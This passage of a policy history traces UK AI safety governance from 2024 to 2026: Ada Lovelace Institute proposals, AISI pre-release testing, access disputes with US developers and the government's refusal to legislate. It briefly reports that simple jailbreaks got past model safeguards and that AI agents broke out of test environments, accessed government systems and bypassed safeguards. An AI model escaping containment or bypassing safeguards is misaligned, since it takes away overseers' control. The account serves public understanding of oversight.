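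Ada therefore wanted tests to be one safeguard alongside binding codes of practice, incident reports and monitoring after release. Andrew Strait, an associate director at Ada, told ITPro (*AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*) that policymakers should be "wary about basing policy decisions on them alone". The study recommended that regulators specify what they want to learn from tests, that funders pay for research into how models work internally, and that affected communities help to design the tests. It also recommended that governments certify outside evaluators and guarantee them access. Under the proposals, AISI would develop clearer standards with industry in the short term. Later, the government would set its own limits on what models may do, and regulators could block releases.

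### AISI's tests and the limits of cooperation

AISI published its first results on 20 May 2024, three days after *Safety first?* appeared. It had tested publicly available models on cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and the ability to act autonomously, and had tried to break their safeguards. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, worked. A public body had found and announced a weakness in products that the companies had already judged fit to sell. The results did not settle the argument about access, since anyone could use these models.

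The stronger answer was AISI's testing later in the year. By October it had completed several tests before release and had begun joint testing with its American counterpart. The two institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. Two of the three companies that Politico had described as holding out in April had therefore given AISI access to unreleased models by the end of the year, without a law requiring it. The joint tests also partly answered Clegg's complaint about duplication, because a company could deal with both governments at once. Meta was the important gap, because it let people download its leading models and could not recall the copies.

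*Early lessons* lists the access a tester needs: a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and the ability to fine-tune the model. This is much more than the ordinary API access that Ada had described in May. But AISI presented these as requirements for good testing and did not say which companies had met them. The list does not include training data, which Ada wanted regulators to be able to demand.

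AISI also had little time. It described three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A more thorough manual examination takes another one to two weeks, and a full examination, with expert red teaming and sometimes human studies, can take several weeks. A worrying result at one level is supposed to trigger the next, but a company that gives AISI only ten days in effect rules out the deepest tests, whatever the first ones find. AISI prepared its methods and draft reports in advance so that it could start at once, but this did not extend the time it was given.

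Cooperation did bring AISI things that might be hard to obtain by law. AISI wanted regular conversations with the engineers who knew a model best, and the results of the company's own tests. Parliament could order a company to hand over a model and its documents, but an engineer forced to attend a meeting may volunteer much less than one who wants AISI's help. Ada could reply that firms that need a regulator's approval have good reason to be open, as a former FDA lawyer had told it in 2023. Nobody had tried either arrangement on frontier AI for long enough to compare them.

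None of this gave AISI any power over a model's release. It wanted governments and companies to agree thresholds, and had begun work on these levels of dangerous ability that would require a developer to take precautions. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU had accepted that governments had a significant role in setting them. *Early lessons* does not say what should happen if a model crosses a threshold and its developer releases it anyway.

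### Two governments promise binding rules

On 6 February 2024 the Conservative government published its response to the consultation on its white paper. It continued to rely on existing regulators and voluntary commitments for the time being, but accepted that developers of the most capable models would eventually face "targeted, binding requirements", as quoted by the Center for AI Safety. Ada welcomed the concession and asked for a law early in the next Parliament. The government did not commit to a date, and AISI still warned in its May progress report that "premature or excessively broad regulation can damage innovation".

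The committee of MPs took a middle position, saying that the next government should be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers and the companies' voluntary commitments proved insufficient. The reports about access therefore mattered beyond AISI, because refusals to share models would be evidence that the commitments were failing.

Labour went further in its manifesto for the July election, promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won, becoming Britain's first government elected on a promise to replace at least part of the voluntary system with law. But the pledge was narrower than Ada's proposals, and probably would not cover a small firm selling voice-cloning software or an employer using a biased hiring tool. ITPro noted that the manifesto gave no details, so voters could not tell whether "binding" meant a duty to let AISI test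 a model or a power to stop its release.

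## The promised law, the narrower remit and the government's refusal, 2025–2026

### AISI gives up bias

In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to a guide to British AI rules by the company Glacis, the new name signalled a narrower focus on national-security threats and less attention to broader issues like bias. AISI's October 2024 account of its methods had left out discrimination, so the new name confirmed a change already under way. The American government did much the same with its own testing body. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, described both organisations as having edged from "safety" towards "security".

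AISI could still argue that a small team should specialise in threats that only a government can test, since an employer or a university can test a hiring tool for bias. But a regulator that examines one hiring tool at a time may never trace the bias to the underlying model, which is why Ada wanted somebody to examine the models themselves.

The government's definition of AI safety stayed broad. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs, still defined it as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether accidental or deliberate. That definition covers a hiring tool that rejects qualified women, but such tools had become a matter for existing regulators. Glacis described the regulators' guidance as a patchwork that creates complexity for firms in several sectors. It also noted that the Data (Use and Access) Act, which became law in June 2025, eased the limits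 on automated decisions about people. Parliament therefore loosened an existing protection a few months after AISI had turned away from bias.

### The bill that did not arrive

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, and in August 2025 the government was still preparing to consult on an AI bill. Ada responded with five tests for the bill, summarised in MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). They included questions about who decides what "safe AI" means, how the government could know whether a system is safe to deploy, and what powers to intervene regulators would have.

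Voluntary testing was weak on all three. AISI chose which dangers to look for, but each developer decided how much danger was acceptable in its own product, and AISI could neither certify a model as safe nor stop its launch. A bill that only gave AISI a right of access would have left the first two problems unsolved, which is presumably why Ada asked about more than whether testing would become compulsory.

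According to MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026*, Ada thought ministers could publish a draft bill as early as April or May 2026 if the consultation opened in late October.

The mood had changed by 10 December, when the Commons held a debate on AI safety secured by the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed. Parallel Parliament's *AI safety* (2025) records that Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, opened his reply with economic growth. He said that the country's prosperity "will be led by science, technology and AI", and pointed to new AI growth zones and more computing power for British researchers. Starting with growth was a fair indication of the government's priorities, although a minister can want both growth and regulation.

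Ada published a national opinion poll the same month and said that the delay was increasingly out of step with public attitudes. Mr Branding's *Only 44% Of UK Public Trust Tech Companies* (2025), a blog post that carried Ada's findings, reported that 89% of the public supported an independent regulator for AI and only 44% trusted technology companies. Modest changes in the wording of the question about a regulator would probably not reverse that majority. The result is weaker evidence for Ada's scheme, because people can favour a regulator without having considered whether they would accept a product they want to use being launched later or not at all.

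Britain still had no frontier AI law at the end of spring 2026. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stated that the country "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance".

### Ada asks for a dedicated regulator

On 13 July 2026 Ada published a report on what should replace the voluntary system. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises it. Ada credited AISI with building world-class technical capacity, but complained that it still relied on the companies' cooperation and had no connection to any regulator that could act on its results. This left a gap between identifying a risk and preventing it. Ada wanted a dedicated regulator to fill that gap, with powers to compel access to models for testing, set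 conditions for their public release, and intervene when somebody identified a harm.

These are largely the powers Ada had wanted since 2023, but in "Safety first?" it had wanted AISI itself to have them, alongside other regulators.

Dividing the work is attractive because a company's engineers have less reason to speak freely to someone who can cancel their launch. AISI's researchers would also have less time for research if they had to write formal decisions and defend them in court. British aviation already divides the work in a similar way. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why an aircraft crashed, and the Civil Aviation Authority regulates airlines.

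However, the division between AISI and the regulator may protect candour less than it seems to. The regulator could make little use of AISI's findings unless AISI passed them on, and a company that expected this might be just as guarded with AISI as with the regulator. Air accident investigators avoid some of this difficulty because they have a legal right to the evidence and do not need anyone's consent. Parliament could give AISI the same kind of right and still leave companies to decide whether to release their models. That would be a much smaller law than the one Ada wanted.

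### AISI's record

By the time Ada's report appeared, voluntary testing had achieved far more than it had in 2024. AISI had tested more than 30 models by late 2025. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) called AISI highly effective and, citing the annual report of AISI's parent department, noted that its tests before release had identified dozens of vulnerabilities. AISI had also recruited leading technical staff for less than the private sector pays. Safety organisations around the world used its testing software, and ten other countries had set up similar bodies, often with British help.

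The best argument for the voluntary route is that when AISI found a weakness before a launch, the developer had the chance to repair it before criminals could use it. Britain got that benefit without waiting for Parliament. Ada's 2024 claim that testing is "only meaningful" with approval powers looks harder to defend given this record.

The count of vulnerabilities does not show how serious they were or how many the developers fixed, and the count of models tested does not show how many others went on sale untested. The successes also reveal little about the situation that worries Ada most, in which AISI thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees. In November, the committee of MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation had enabled AISI's "invaluable work" but did not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public and company assessments differed.

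### Washington intervenes

In June 2026 a US government order showed that access could fail for a reason that had little to do with the companies. The Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The company could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, according to the University of Surrey's announcement of a policy paper on the episode. Users in allied countries lost access without warning. The department lifted the controls on 1 July.

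A week later researchers told MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). The Commons science committee gave a similar warning the next day, and said that Britain might not be able to rely even on allies for access.

The June order affected everyone who used the models. AISI's own position came into question in September. On the 9th, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had, for the first time, been absent from a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026) described in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* fears in Britain that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier AI.

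Those fears soon looked justified. Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with AISI until American officials had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quoted an unnamed US official, who explained that "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. If so, the policy may also explain why AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. Neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation.

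Britain got its access back within three weeks. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI would go on testing the most powerful models before release, and said that the two governments had worked closely to achieve this. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, according to Stan (2026) in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

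Ada's side can cite these events as evidence that an arrangement with no legal basis can end in a day, and that AISI had no remedy when this one did. The government's side can use them to argue that the important decisions are made in Washington, where an Act of the British Parliament has no force.

Which reading is better depends on how the American government applies pressure. In September it reportedly made a request. A company with a British legal duty to submit its models could have told the White House that it had no choice if it wanted to launch in Britain, and the White House might well have relented. The June measure, however, was an order under American law. A company caught between that order and a British statute would have obeyed the order and left the British market, at least for a time. A British law would therefore have helped against reluctant companies and informal pressure,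 but not against an export ban. The Surrey paper's recommendation that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other, instead of relying on commercial contracts, addresses the risk of such a ban.

Under an export ban, a British law could still keep an untested model off the British market until AISI had examined it. This would protect people in Britain from faults in the products they use, but not from foreign attackers, and AISI would know less about how to defend against those attackers.

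### The committee's ten gaps

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November. Seven of its eleven members, including the chair, Liam Byrne, belonged to the governing party. The committee wrote that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had recently damaged public trust in AI by breaking out of test environments, accessing government systems and bypassing safeguards. It argued that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risks society should accept.

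The committee identified ten gaps in the British system. Ada had proposed ways to address nearly all of them three years earlier, in *Safe before sale*.

| Gap identified by the committee | Ada's proposal of December 2023 |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Regulator sets thresholds in binding guidance as methods improve |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Legal right of access for the regulator, with tiers for auditors and civil society |
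| No independent verification of safety claims | Third-party audit |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Notice of large training runs, but no approval |
| No proof of safety required before release | Approval gate before wide release |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Duty to report incidents and near misses |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Regulator can refuse approval; developer must restrict or withdraw a harmful model |
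| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Limited release first, for example to vetted researchers |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Clearer liability rules and possibly an ombudsman |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Legal protection for employees who report dangers |

The committee went furthest beyond Ada in the fourth row. Requiring approval before release does not address the risk that a model escapes from a test or causes damage while only its developer is using it, and by late 2026 that risk was no longer hypothetical.

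The committee also thought that no single kind of law would be enough and suggested that Britain might need five approaches together: targeted rules for known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The general duty is the most interesting addition to Ada's scheme because it would make developers responsible even for harms that no regulator had thought to test for. However, courts might struggle to decide what precautions were reasonable.

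The MPs conceded one of the government's main points. Most of the companies that build the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, the files needed to run a copy, and such models are difficult to control once released.

The committee soon experienced voluntary disclosure directly in an exchange with Anthropic. The company had let METR, an independent evaluation group, examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025. Byrne wrote to ask why parts of METR's report were blacked out. In a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, the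 company's head of UK and Ireland replied that the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster (White, 2026). Anthropic would not give them to the committee. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

The public knew about the acceleration only because Anthropic had volunteered the data, which counts in favour of cooperation. But Anthropic also decided which parts Parliament could see. White wrote that the company greatly valued its work with AISI. She also pointed the committee to a new essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that set out five principles for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves. So at least one leading developer was asking for some kind of legislation, though White did not say whether it should include compulsory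 testing in Britain.

### Reynolds says no

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of senior MPs that AI could advance faster than human control of it. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's assessment that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and he wanted the G20 group of large economies to reach a deal in 2027.

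Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out acting alone. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that he rejected calls for a law requiring independent testing of advanced models. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quoted him telling the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks go away. According to *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI* (Faisal, 2026), he argued that the best models appear first in the United States and then, after a time lag, in China, and that if Britain took a legal step and lost access to them as a result, "that would be counterproductive".

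Reynolds was right that Britain cannot stop a dangerous model from being built in California. Ada's proposals, however, mainly concern the terms on which a company may offer its model in Britain, and his argument against those depends on how likely companies are to leave. Developers have not abandoned the American states that have laws on frontier AI. But a regulator that could veto a launch would be a much greater burden than those states' reporting rules, and Britain is a smaller market than the United States or the EU. The risk Reynolds described is therefore real if a regulator can block releases. It is a weaker objection to compulsory access for AISI, because the leading companies say they value that testing and would be giving up a market to avoid tests they already take part in.

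He also has to explain why Britain lost access in June and September even though it had no such law. Not having one may still have made the American government more willing to restore access after the second interruption.

The government's reason for waiting had changed since Bletchley. Sunak had wanted evidence from AISI's tests before he legislated. Reynolds objected that Britain lacked the leverage to impose a law on foreign developers, and more testing by AISI will not change that. A G20 agreement might, but the United States and China would have to consent to it.
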